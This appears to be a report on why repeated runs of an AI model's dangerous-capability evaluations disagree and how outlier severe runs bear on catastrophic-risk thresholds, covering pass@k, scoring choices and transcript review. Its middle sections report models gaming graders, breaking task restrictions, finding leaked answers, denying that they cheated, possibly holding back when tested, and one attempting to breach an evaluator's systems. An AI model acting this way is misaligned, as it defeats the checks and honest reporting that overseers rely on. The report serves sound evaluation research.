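# Outlier runs in repeated AI model evaluations and the setting of catastrophic-risk thresholds

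## Why do repeated runs of one model give different results?

In an AI model evaluation, people give a model a task and score what it does. Developers, government institutes and independent groups use evaluations to look for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack. The results inform the decision whether to release the model, and with what safeguards. A model that fails a task once may succeed on the next attempt, so evaluators often set the same task many times and then have to interpret results that disagree. This report covers the hard case, in which nearly all the results look harmless and a few look alarming.

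A run is one attempt by a model at an evaluation task, from the starting prompt to the scored result. On a quiz question, a run may be one sentence long. Runs are much longer when the model works as an agent, acting through a surrounding program called a scaffold, as it typically does in tests of hacking ability. The model writes a command, the scaffold carries it out and returns the output, and the model reads that output and writes the next command, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

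### Sampling, servers and tools

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the choice is partly random at any temperature above zero, while at zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should in theory produce the same text every time.

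In practice, setting the temperature to 0 usually doesn't make a model's output identical across runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

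The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last few. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling at that moment, which is effectively random to the user. When Thinking Machines made the software add in a fixed order, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but the software ran more slowly.

Such tiny differences only matter when possible next tokens have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several types of chip and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. Even one different token can change the rest of the output, because the model computes each token from the text before it.

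Agents add sources of variation that have little to do with the model itself. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task instructions, tool errors, retry rules, time-outs and the behaviour of outside services. If a web search times out in one run and works in another, the two runs diverge at that point, even if the model would otherwise have written the same words in both.

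### How large the differences are

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the combined effect of these causes in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which an agent repairs the code and automated tests check the repair. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds and at two temperatures, and put each of these twelve setups through the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs on individual problems.

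When each setup was run ten times without changes, its best and worst scores on the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate the variation. At that setting, one model, Qwen3-32B, scored between 19.8% and 25.2%.

These figures understate how much results vary on any single task, because averaging over 500 tasks cancels out most of the variation. Two other measures show it better. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, which evaluators estimate by averaging over runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. (In a test for dangerous abilities, "success" means the model did the dangerous thing, so a high figure is a bad sign.) In *Claw-Eval*, another agent benchmark, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe pass@k as a measure of a model's capability ceiling. They pair it with a reliability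 floor, the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed.

DeepSWE-preview, one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, had a pass@1 of 34.4%. With five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so it both solved and failed about 37% of the tasks. Devstral-2, a stronger agent in the study, was more consistent but still had mixed results on about 27% of the tasks.

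Some evidence seems to point the other way. Ye and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each task at temperature 0 and found that results varied much less between repeats than between models, with a typical standard deviation of 1.2% between repeats on their 161 general tasks. But this is again an average over many tasks, and the models were often far apart. The study shows that a few repeats can rank quite different models on a broad benchmark, but not that they can establish what one model can do on one task.

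Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured this variation in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They had six pairings of agent and model each attempt a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, 52 times under fixed settings. Excluding the few runs that broke the task's rules, which had the highest scores, runs of one pairing typically varied more (a standard deviation of 0.0107 on the study's accuracy scale) than the averages of the six pairings did (a spread of 0.0095). Comparing two agents on the same model by three runs each would have put the weaker agent ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. An evaluator testing whether a model can carry out one particular attack is also working with a single task, so their situation is much closer to this study's than to that of someone reading a leaderboard.

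Runs also disagree much more on some tasks than on others. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one setup five times on the same 32 test points. The setup passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) covers 432 configurations, with five runs each, on several scientific tasks, and scores how consistently repeated runs fell on the same side of a set threshold. The pooled score was 0.86, but it fell to 0.73 on a task of estimating redshifts, where repeated runs disagreed far more often than on the other tasks.

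So the variation comes mostly from borderline tasks, which a model can do only sometimes. This is a problem for safety testing because a model that is acquiring a dangerous ability will presumably go through a stage when the dangerous task is borderline, which is when its results should vary most between runs.

### Why long tasks split into many failures and a few successes

Two runs that Bjarnason and colleagues followed token by token show the mechanism most clearly. Both tried to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework, at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were the same. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. "Let me check" is not a better phrase than "Let me search",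 but it happened to lead to a different first command, whose output shaped the rest of the run.

Repeated runs of one model diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview on one scaffold, the typical pair of runs first differed at the fifth token at the usual temperature. At temperature 0, the typical pair still diverged, but not until the 56th token.

Longer tasks amplify this effect. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the basic arithmetic in *SaaS-Bench*, a benchmark of office work across business web applications. Suppose a task has 12 checkpoints and an agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all 12 is 0.95^12, or about 54%. With 60 checkpoints, the chance falls below 5%, or about two runs in 50. An agent that is good at every step can therefore fail a long task on nearly every run and still complete it occasionally.

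The steps in a real task aren't independent, and this tends to push runs further apart. In one SaaS-Bench task, an agent had to enter a client in an accounting program as a company but entered an individual instead. It then attached the invoices and the payment to the wrong record. That first step was worth one point out of 33, but the agent lost ten because of the mistake. A run that gets a step like this wrong and doesn't notice loses all the points that depend on it, which a run that gets the step right can still earn.

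Shi and colleagues call this bifurcation. At certain decision points, a small random difference commits the agent to one path, and it may not have enough steps left to switch to another. In their clearest case, a model attempted the same personnel task three times from an identical starting state and scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different task, one model scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while another scored 0.10 all three times, so some failures are stable across runs. The bifurcation account rests on case studies of this kind, and three runs are far too few to show the shape of a distribution. Still, the account fits the token-level evidence well and explains why a long task may produce many low scores and a few high ones, with little in between.

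### Terms used in safety decisions

A capability is something a model can do when it or its user tries. For example, a model that breaks into a test server when a user asks it to has a hacking capability. A propensity is how often a model does something unprompted under stated conditions. If a model told only to fix a bug also deletes the activity logs in 3 out of 100 runs, it has shown a propensity of about 3% to delete logs in that setting.

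Measuring a capability requires elicitation, the work evaluators put into prompts, tools and retries to bring out a model's full ability. The choice of temperature also affects the result. On one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench tasks with its usual random sampling, but only 20.4% at temperature 0, which turns the randomness off. An evaluator who used temperature 0 to get more consistent results would have underestimated the agent's success rate by about a third.

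Developers compare evaluation results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said in advance that they must strengthen safeguards or not deploy the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has several, called Critical Capability Levels. One is the ability to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

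An alert threshold is a level below the capability threshold that triggers closer testing but does not yet require safeguards. Google sets its alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels because a model might otherwise reach a critical level before the next full assessment. For example, a developer whose capability threshold is a complete attack on a company network might set its alert threshold at completing half of the attack's stages.

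A rule-out is a finding that a model is clearly below a capability threshold. A developer would have grounds for one if its model could not get past the first stage of that attack, even with good tools and many retries. The finding matters because, under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment.

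### A worked example with 50 runs

Suppose a developer runs model A 50 times on one hacking task and scores each run from 0 to 100 for severity, meaning how far the model got towards serious damage. The capability threshold is 80. In 48 runs the model stalls early and scores 17. In the other two it gets nearly all the way to serious damage and scores 92.

A run is severe if its result reaches the level that the evaluator has marked as a sign of catastrophic risk. Model A has two severe runs. Both are also outlier runs, because their results are far from those of most other runs of the same model on the same task. If all 50 runs had scored 92, they would all be severe without any being outliers.

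The developer also tests model B, which scores 20 in each of its 50 runs. The usual ways of summarizing 50 scores as one number give the following results.

| Summary | What it means | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The sum of all scores divided by the number of runs | 20 | 20 |
| Median | The middle score when the runs stand in order from lowest to highest | 17 | 20 |
| 95th percentile | The score that at least 95% of runs do not exceed | 17 | 20 |
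| Maximum | The highest score in any run | 92 | 20 |
| Pass@1 for reaching 80 | The share of runs that score 80 or more | 4% | 0% |

Model A's mean is (48 × 17 + 2 × 92) / 50 = 20, the same as model B's, although model A crossed the threshold twice and model B never came near it. Model A even looks safer by the median. The 95th percentile also misses the two severe runs, because the other 48 make up 96% of the total.

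If the 50 runs are representative, a user who gives model A one attempt at the task has about a 4% chance of a severe result, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only two severe results. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one severe result (pass@10) rises to roughly one in three. For model B, the estimate remains zero with ten attempts.

Across these 50 runs, model A's mean and median scores are both about 60 points below the threshold, but its maximum is 12 points above it. A developer who uses the mean or median would record a rule-out, while one who uses the maximum would have to add safeguards or hold the model back.

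## Is an extreme run a real result or an error?

Model A scored 92 in two of its 50 runs, but the score alone doesn't show why. The model may have carried out the attack, or it may have found the answer in a file that the task's designers forgot to delete. The grader (the program or person that scores each run) may have made a mistake. The 48 low scores need checking too, since a run can score 17 because a server crashed halfway through. Evaluators find the cause of a score by reading the run's transcript, a step-by-step record of the model's output, its commands and their results.

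### False high scores

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its old transcripts for runs that had succeeded by cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) divides the cases into solution contamination and grader gaming. In solution contamination, the model obtains the answer, for instance by finding an online walkthrough of a hacking challenge. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by disabling the checks in a coding test. Grader gaming is better known as reward hacking, though some researchers also use that term for solution contamination.

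CAISI found successes due to cheating in at least 0.3% of its transcripts on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 4.8% on its version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit one particular software flaw. The CVE-Bench grader gave some models credit for crashing the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the flaw. Cheating at these rates barely changes an average score, but model A's two severe runs are only 4% of its total, so cheating at the CVE-Bench rate could account for both.

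Sometimes the evaluation setup gives the model access to the answers. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks the developer used were vulnerable to some degree. Agents could find reference solutions through web search or in the stored history of the code they were supposed to repair. The developer removed the code history from the affected tasks, then checked its runs with an automated judge and by hand, and found no significant reward hacking. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, a scaffold from a benchmark's official repository included real test questions among the worked examples it showed the model. The researchers noticed this only after they had finished the runs, and they dropped that scaffold from the analysis.

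Elicitation can also produce false high scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a task in which the model speeds up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation. Earlier system cards had included two variants ("multicore" and "vec") that used the same kernel but restricted which optimizations were allowed. Anthropic's scaffold repeatedly prompted the model to consider whether it could do more. This often led recent Claude models to break the restrictions, and the grader didn't reject the extra speedups.

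Anthropic concluded that these scores were "spuriously high" because they reflected both skill and willingness to violate instructions. It stopped relying on both variants and kept a "hard" one, which has a threshold of a 100-fold speedup and no such restrictions. This seems sensible, since a model can't raise its score by breaking restrictions if there are none. The case also shows that stronger elicitation may produce more rule-breaking, so evaluators who use it need to check high scores more carefully.

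### False low scores

Models often score misleadingly low in safety tests because they refuse tasks that look dangerous. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that ran each of Cybench's 40 challenges ten times and produced unexpectedly low scores. In some of the low-scoring transcripts, the model declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of these cases, so the researchers built an AI judge to find them. They also had to widen their definition of refusal, because some models abandoned a challenge while claiming it was unsolvable.

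A refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards, but it provides little evidence about what the model could do for a user who got around them. An evaluator who scores refusals as ordinary failures may therefore rule out a dangerous capability when the runs don't justify it.

Faulty tasks and graders can also lower scores. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark that simulates airline customer service and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. In some, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Without the 25 flawed tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The paper also gives examples from other evaluations, including a scoring bug that led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

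Crashes are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that up to 6% of the company's runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had been failing because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's system shut down an agent's working environment as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended computing resources, even for a brief spike in memory use.

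Anthropic then tested the same Claude model at six resource settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amounts to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Up to three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra resources let the agent use approaches that a tight limit ruled out, such as installing large software packages.

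A crashed run isn't necessarily a success that the evaluator missed, and a resource limit can change what a test measures. The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, raising memory to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points. In a test of dangerous abilities, the right limit depends on what resources a real attacker would have. Someone planning a major cyberattack can probably rent a larger computer, which is a reason to test with generous limits.

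Time limits and token limits have similar effects. The Terminal-Bench team later recalibrated its tasks with Anthropic's method, running them with a large surplus of resources and then choosing limits that didn't affect the final scores. The new version, 4.0, has fewer time-outs and errors than the last, and most of those that remain are refusals or runs that hit the output cap. Weak elicitation can also lower scores. In the evaluations Kirgis and colleagues surveyed, adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%.

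A model may also hold back when it recognises a test. If that happens in most runs, the few high runs may reflect its ability more accurately than the low ones.

### Finding the real cases among the flags

Evaluators can't closely read thousands of long transcripts, so they use AI judges to pick out the ones that people should check. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes one such system. Three models review each transcript alongside the task's intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each model flags possible cheating, rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and cites the supporting messages. CAISI reported the cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

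Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when severe runs are rare. Suppose a developer has 10,000 runs, of which 10 (0.1%) are severe, and a judge that flags every severe run but also 1% of the harmless ones. The judge flags the 10 severe runs and about 100 harmless ones, so only about one in eleven flags is correct. A developer who reported the flags without checking them would put the severe rate at 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

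Small samples have the same problem. In a set of 50 harmless runs, this judge would raise two or more false alarms about 9% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. If a judge had assigned Model A's two severe scores and nobody had read the transcripts, those scores could be false alarms too.

Requiring a second judge to agree would reduce false flags. If the two judges made mistakes independently, both would falsely flag only about one of the 9,990 harmless runs. But both may well make the same mistake on a confusing transcript, so the gain is likely to be smaller. CAISI reduced false alarms by giving its reviewer models the intended solutions and by writing clearer task rules. Reading 110 flagged transcripts by hand is also feasible, and it settles most of the doubt about those runs.

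Reviewing only the flagged transcripts doesn't catch severe runs that the judge missed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators looking for rare and serious events should focus on avoiding misses, because people can easily remove false alarms afterwards. CAISI took a similar approach, starting with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the transcripts that the judge did not flag, which is the only one of these steps that can show how much it misses.

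*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) provides some evidence on how often automated judges miss cheating. It compared a judge's verdicts on 90 runs with the rulings of another benchmark's auditors. The judge flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors had ruled to be cheating. In the run it missed, the incriminating script never entered the record that the judge read. This is a good result, but eleven cases are too few to give a reliable miss rate, and a judge can't detect cheating when the evidence is missing from the record.

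Asking the model whether it cheated is less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on its hacking evaluations, in which every model it examined had sometimes attempted to cheat. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently admit to these attempts when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it treats its automated counts of cheating as lower bounds.

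### METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Once evaluators have found the cheating runs, they have to decide how to count them. This decision made a very large difference to the result of an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June 2026 by METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models (METR, 2026).

METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways and gave a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data at that confidence level) for two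 of them.

| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and the highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle interval extends past five years of full-time work.

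Each method also depends on a doubtful assumption. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may just have taken an easier route. Counting it as a success assumes the shortcut demonstrates the ability the task was designed to test. Discarding it assumes the remaining runs are a fair sample, which is hard to believe when the discarded runs include every attempt at some of the longest tasks.

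METR still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The time-horizon test alone could not have supported that conclusion. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Should evaluators exclude outlier runs?

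The argument for excluding an invalid run is that it doesn't measure the ability in question. If model A scored 92 by reading a leaked password, the score isn't evidence of whether it could break into a network without one. Counting the run could lead the developer to delay a harmless model, and repeated false alarms might make its staff slower to respond to a real alarm.

One argument for keeping such runs, which Kirgis and colleagues call the "a win is a win" principle, is that an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has still succeeded, and real attackers don't follow an evaluator's rules. They reply that an evaluation is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so what matters is whether the agent would still succeed if the setting changed slightly.

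I think that reply gives the right test, but the test doesn't always justify excluding a run. An answer copied from a benchmark's website is useless against a real target, but a generic attack that crashes a server may work just as well outside the test, even if the evaluator wanted the model to exploit a different flaw. Such a run doesn't show that the model can exploit the intended flaw, but an evaluator concerned with damage to servers should still count it.

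Excluding runs also calls for caution because severe runs are so few that removing one or two can reverse a decision. The table shows how model A's result would depend on what the developer found in the transcripts.

| What the transcripts show | Severe runs among valid runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both severe runs are genuine | 2 of 50 | 4% |
| One severe run used a leaked password | 1 of 49 | 2% |
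| Both severe runs used a leaked password | 0 of 48 | 0% |
| Both severe runs are genuine, but ten low runs crashed | 2 of 40 | 5% |

In the third row, model A's alarming result would become a clean record. This gives a developer who wants to release the model a strong incentive to find something wrong with two particular transcripts, and no similar incentive to look for crashes among the other 48.

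Often the best response is to close the loophole and run the task again. If model A still reaches 92 after the developer removes the password, the objection to the first result is much weaker. If it doesn't, the first result may still be genuine, because a model with a true severe rate of 4% would produce no severe results in 50 new runs about 13% of the time. For the rest of this example, we assume that both severe runs are genuine and that none of the low runs crashed.

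### Rules that guard against choosing afterwards

The main protection is to write down the grounds for excluding a run before seeing any scores. A developer could, for example, exclude runs in which the server failed or the model found a leaked answer, whether the score was high or low. The rules should also cover what happens to an excluded run. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare and automatically scoring them as failures when they are common. It gives no cutoff for "rare", so evaluators who follow this advice need to choose one in advance.

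The definition of cheating has to be specific enough for two reviewers to apply it the same way. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts a run as an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out the action and its commands show the purpose. AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each counted case against the commands, the instructions and the grader. The researchers excluded eleven borderline cases from the count but listed them in the released data so that others could disagree.

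Evaluators also need to read low-scoring transcripts. If they check only the high ones, every error they find will lower the severe rate, and they will never discover a refusal or crash that hid a dangerous ability. Kirgis and colleagues had a milder form of the opposite problem in their airline study. They developed their criteria by looking at tasks that nearly every agent had failed, which is much better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them.

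A developer can read all of 50 runs. For larger sets, Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling very high and very low scores, results close to the pass mark, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. They also recommend that human reviewers not know what result the researchers expect. In a release decision, the reviewers would therefore not know whether excluding a run would clear the model.

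No list of criteria will anticipate every fault. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* could hardly have included a rule about test questions in an official scaffold, and it was right to drop the results when the questions were found. When evaluators exclude runs for a reason they discover late, they should say so and give the result with and without those runs. METR's three estimates are a good model, because a reader who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate could not have known how much depended on the treatment of cheating.

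### What a cheating run can still show

A run that doesn't count as evidence of a capability may still be evidence of a propensity. If model A reads a leaked password after the developer has told it not to search for credentials, the run shows that the model will sometimes ignore an explicit restriction to get a better score, but not that it can break into a network. METR marks cheating runs as failures in its standard capability estimate and also lists cheating among the tested model's undesirable propensities.

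A failed attempt to cheat doesn't affect a capability score, but it matters as much as a successful one for measuring propensity, so *OWE-Bench* includes attempts that were blocked or that the agent later reversed. Attempts can be much more common than the successes that CAISI found. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in AISI's tests. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often.

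A run in which the model cheats can reveal a dangerous capability other than the one being tested. On a task that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable, one model tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems. An evaluator who deleted such a run as invalid would lose some of the most important evidence from the test.

However, propensity figures can depend heavily on the instructions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and measured how often agents used them. GPT-5.4 used them in 62.2% of runs with the basic prompt and 37.8% with a prompt that added a rule about validation. A Kimi model's rate barely changed, at 20.5% and 21.1%. Developers who report how often a model cheats therefore also need to report the exact instructions, and shouldn't assume that a rule that reduces cheating in one model will reduce it in another.

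## Which summary of the runs should be compared with a capability threshold?

After checking the transcripts, a developer has a list of valid scores, but a capability threshold is usually a single level. The developer therefore has to summarize the scores as one number, and for model A the result of the comparison depends on which summary they choose. AI developers have no common rule for this choice, and they often use several summaries in the same document.

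### What developers report

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on programming and research tasks to see how close it was to automating AI research. The summary of the runs that is compared with the threshold varies by task.

| Task | Threshold | Reported result | Typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 100-fold speedup | Best run: 252-fold | Mean also above |
| Write a scaffold that improves a weaker model's score on a text-based task | 0.9 | Best run: 0.975 | Mean below |
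| Forecast a time series (hard version) | Error no higher than 5.3 | Best run: 5.71 | Necessarily no better |
| Train a four-legged robot (two versions) | 12 | Best runs: 19.48 and 19.16 | Medians also above |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4-fold speedup on average | 16.5-fold | The threshold applies to the average |
| Solve 45 hard SWE-bench problems | Over 50%, averaged over ten trials | 21 problems (47%) | The threshold applies to the average |

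The choice of summary made no difference on the kernel and robot tasks, because typical runs also passed. It mattered on the scaffold task, where the best run passed but the mean did not, and Anthropic recorded the threshold as crossed. On the hard forecasting task, even the best run fell short, which is better evidence of inability than a low average would be.

The SWE-bench result is an average because the threshold requires a model to "reliably" complete most tasks of a certain length, and one success in ten wouldn't be reliable.

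A reported score can also be a maximum over versions of the model, which is less visible than a maximum over runs. Anthropic tested versions from several points in training, and many of the dangerous-capability results in its final assessment come from whichever version scored highest. A score averaged over runs can therefore still be the highest average among the versions, which makes the assessment more cautious.

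Anthropic faced the same choice of summary when it surveyed 18 of its technical staff, although the figures were their estimates of how much the model helped them, not scores from runs. The company would rule out the capability if the median estimated productivity boost was below 3× and fewer than half the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher. None thought it could. The median improvement was 100%, or 2×, but the mean was 220%, or 3.2×, so the same limit applied to the mean would not have ruled out the capability.

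A median is defensible here, since a few overly high guesses can distort the mean of 18 answers. But it doesn't show whether a few people had learned to get much more out of the model than their colleagues.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses a different summary of the runs for each of three kinds of hacking test. For capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model exploits a program to find hidden text, OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times and reports pass@12. On its cyber range, a set of 15 attacks on simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI reports pass@1 over three runs to test whether the model consistently finds fairly simple flaws.

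OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary, but not sufficient, for high hacking capability. Because of the CVE-Bench requirement, a model can't qualify on the more lenient tests alone. A model that solved many hard challenges once each, but seldom succeeded on a given attempt, might not qualify.

Biology tests vary even more in which summary they use. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counts a result as notable in one test if the median expert rates the model's help at 2 or more out of 4. A more serious signal requires a third of the experts, and at least three, to give it a 4. In another test, the trigger is the mean number of critical errors in virus-production protocols written with the model's help. In a third test, it would have been enough for one of the ten participants to produce a credible plan for a catastrophic agent with substantial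 help from the model, but none did.

More recent results tend to be reported as averages and full counts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs on one hacking benchmark and in 245 of 250 on another. Anthropic no longer ran the automated research tasks from the table, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test by the security company Irregular, gives two summaries of the same results. The OpenAI model had an average success rate of 59% on long, multi-stage attacks, and it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios.

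### Estimating pass@k

Reporting pass@12 from 16 runs requires a way to estimate what would happen in 12 attempts without repeating the whole experiment. If n is the number of runs and c the number that succeeded, the standard estimator is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no success, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one. If the runs are independent, any k of the n runs are a fair sample of k attempts by the model. The estimator effectively averages the results over every such sample.

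For model A, n is 50, c is 2 and k is 10. A group of ten runs leaves out 40, and the chance that both severe runs are among those 40 is (40/50) × (39/49), or about 64%. Pass@10 is therefore about 36%.

This is slightly higher than the 34% we get by putting the observed 4% success rate into the formula for independent attempts, 1 − 0.96^10. That shortcut gives too low an answer on average because pass@10 flattens out as the success rate rises, so overestimating the rate raises the answer by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. The estimator above is unbiased, so its errors would average to zero over many repetitions of the evaluation.

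An estimate from a single evaluation can still be far off. With one severe run instead of two, model A's estimated pass@10 would be 20%, and with three it would be 50%.

The formula also shows that pass@12 is lenient when estimated from 16 runs. One success in 16 gives a challenge a score of 75%, two give 95% and three give 99%, so the overall score is close to the share of challenges that the model solved at least once. OpenAI says it recorded the metric "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is a run), but this wording doesn't make clear whether OpenAI used this estimator or selected runs in some other way.

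Pass@k has to be calculated for each task before averaging over tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts at one task and never at another. Its average success rate is 10%, and putting this into the formula for ten independent attempts gives 65%. The correct average is about 45%, because the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 89% on the first task and zero on the second.

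Real results can be just as uneven. OpenAI reports that when Irregular tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on 11 long attack scenarios, the model solved five and had an average success rate of 11%. That average doesn't match its performance on either group of scenarios, because it must have succeeded in roughly a quarter of its attempts on the five it solved, and it failed every attempt on the other six.

### When the best run matters most

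One genuine success shows that a model has a capability. If model A broke into a network in two of 50 runs, it can do so, and the 48 failures help estimate how many attempts a user would need.

Trying again may cost very little. At a success rate of 4%, an attacker needs 25 attempts on average and 74 for a 95% chance of at least one success. To exploit a flaw in widely used software, the attacker can install a copy on their own computer, run all 74 attempts overnight, and use a program to check which ones worked. They can then reuse a working exploit on other machines until the owners fix the flaw. For this attacker, model A is nearly as useful as a model that succeeds every time, and the main difference is a higher computing cost.

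The kernel task works the same way. Anyone can time a program, so an AI company could run a model 100 times and keep the fastest kernel. A slow average wouldn't matter much if the best kernel saved computing time in every later training run.

Using the best run also partly compensates for limited testing. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompts, scaffolds or further training might bring out more ability. The gap can be large. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a best kernel speedup of 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. An unusually good run with an ordinary scaffold may be an early sign of what a better scaffold would produce regularly.

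Attackers can also learn from their failures, but pass@k is calculated as if each attempt started afresh. It could therefore underestimate the chance of success for a persistent user with good feedback. Anthropic tested whether models benefit from earlier attempts on a biology task in which the model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones. It gave models eight reports from an older model's attempts, with their scores, and told them to improve on those approaches. Claude Mythos 5.1 did better on every metric with the reports, although it also had more time and a larger token budget. A real user without reliable scores would presumably gain less.

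### When the average matters most

All of this depends on the user being able to tell successes from failures and discard the failures with little consequence. A failed attack on a live network may alert its defenders, and a biology protocol that doesn't work may look exactly like one that does.

A simple model covers both problems. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the effort, either because defenders shut the attacker out or because the attacker mistakes the failure for a success and relies on it. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance that the effort eventually succeeds is then:

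p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

Failures that only lead to another attempt can be left out of the calculation, because they don't change the relative odds of the two possible endings. The table compares model A with a model that succeeds half the time.

| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Eventual success, p = 4% | Eventual success, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 81% | 99% |
| 10% | 29% | 91% |
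| 50% | 8% | 67% |
| 100% | 4% | 50% |

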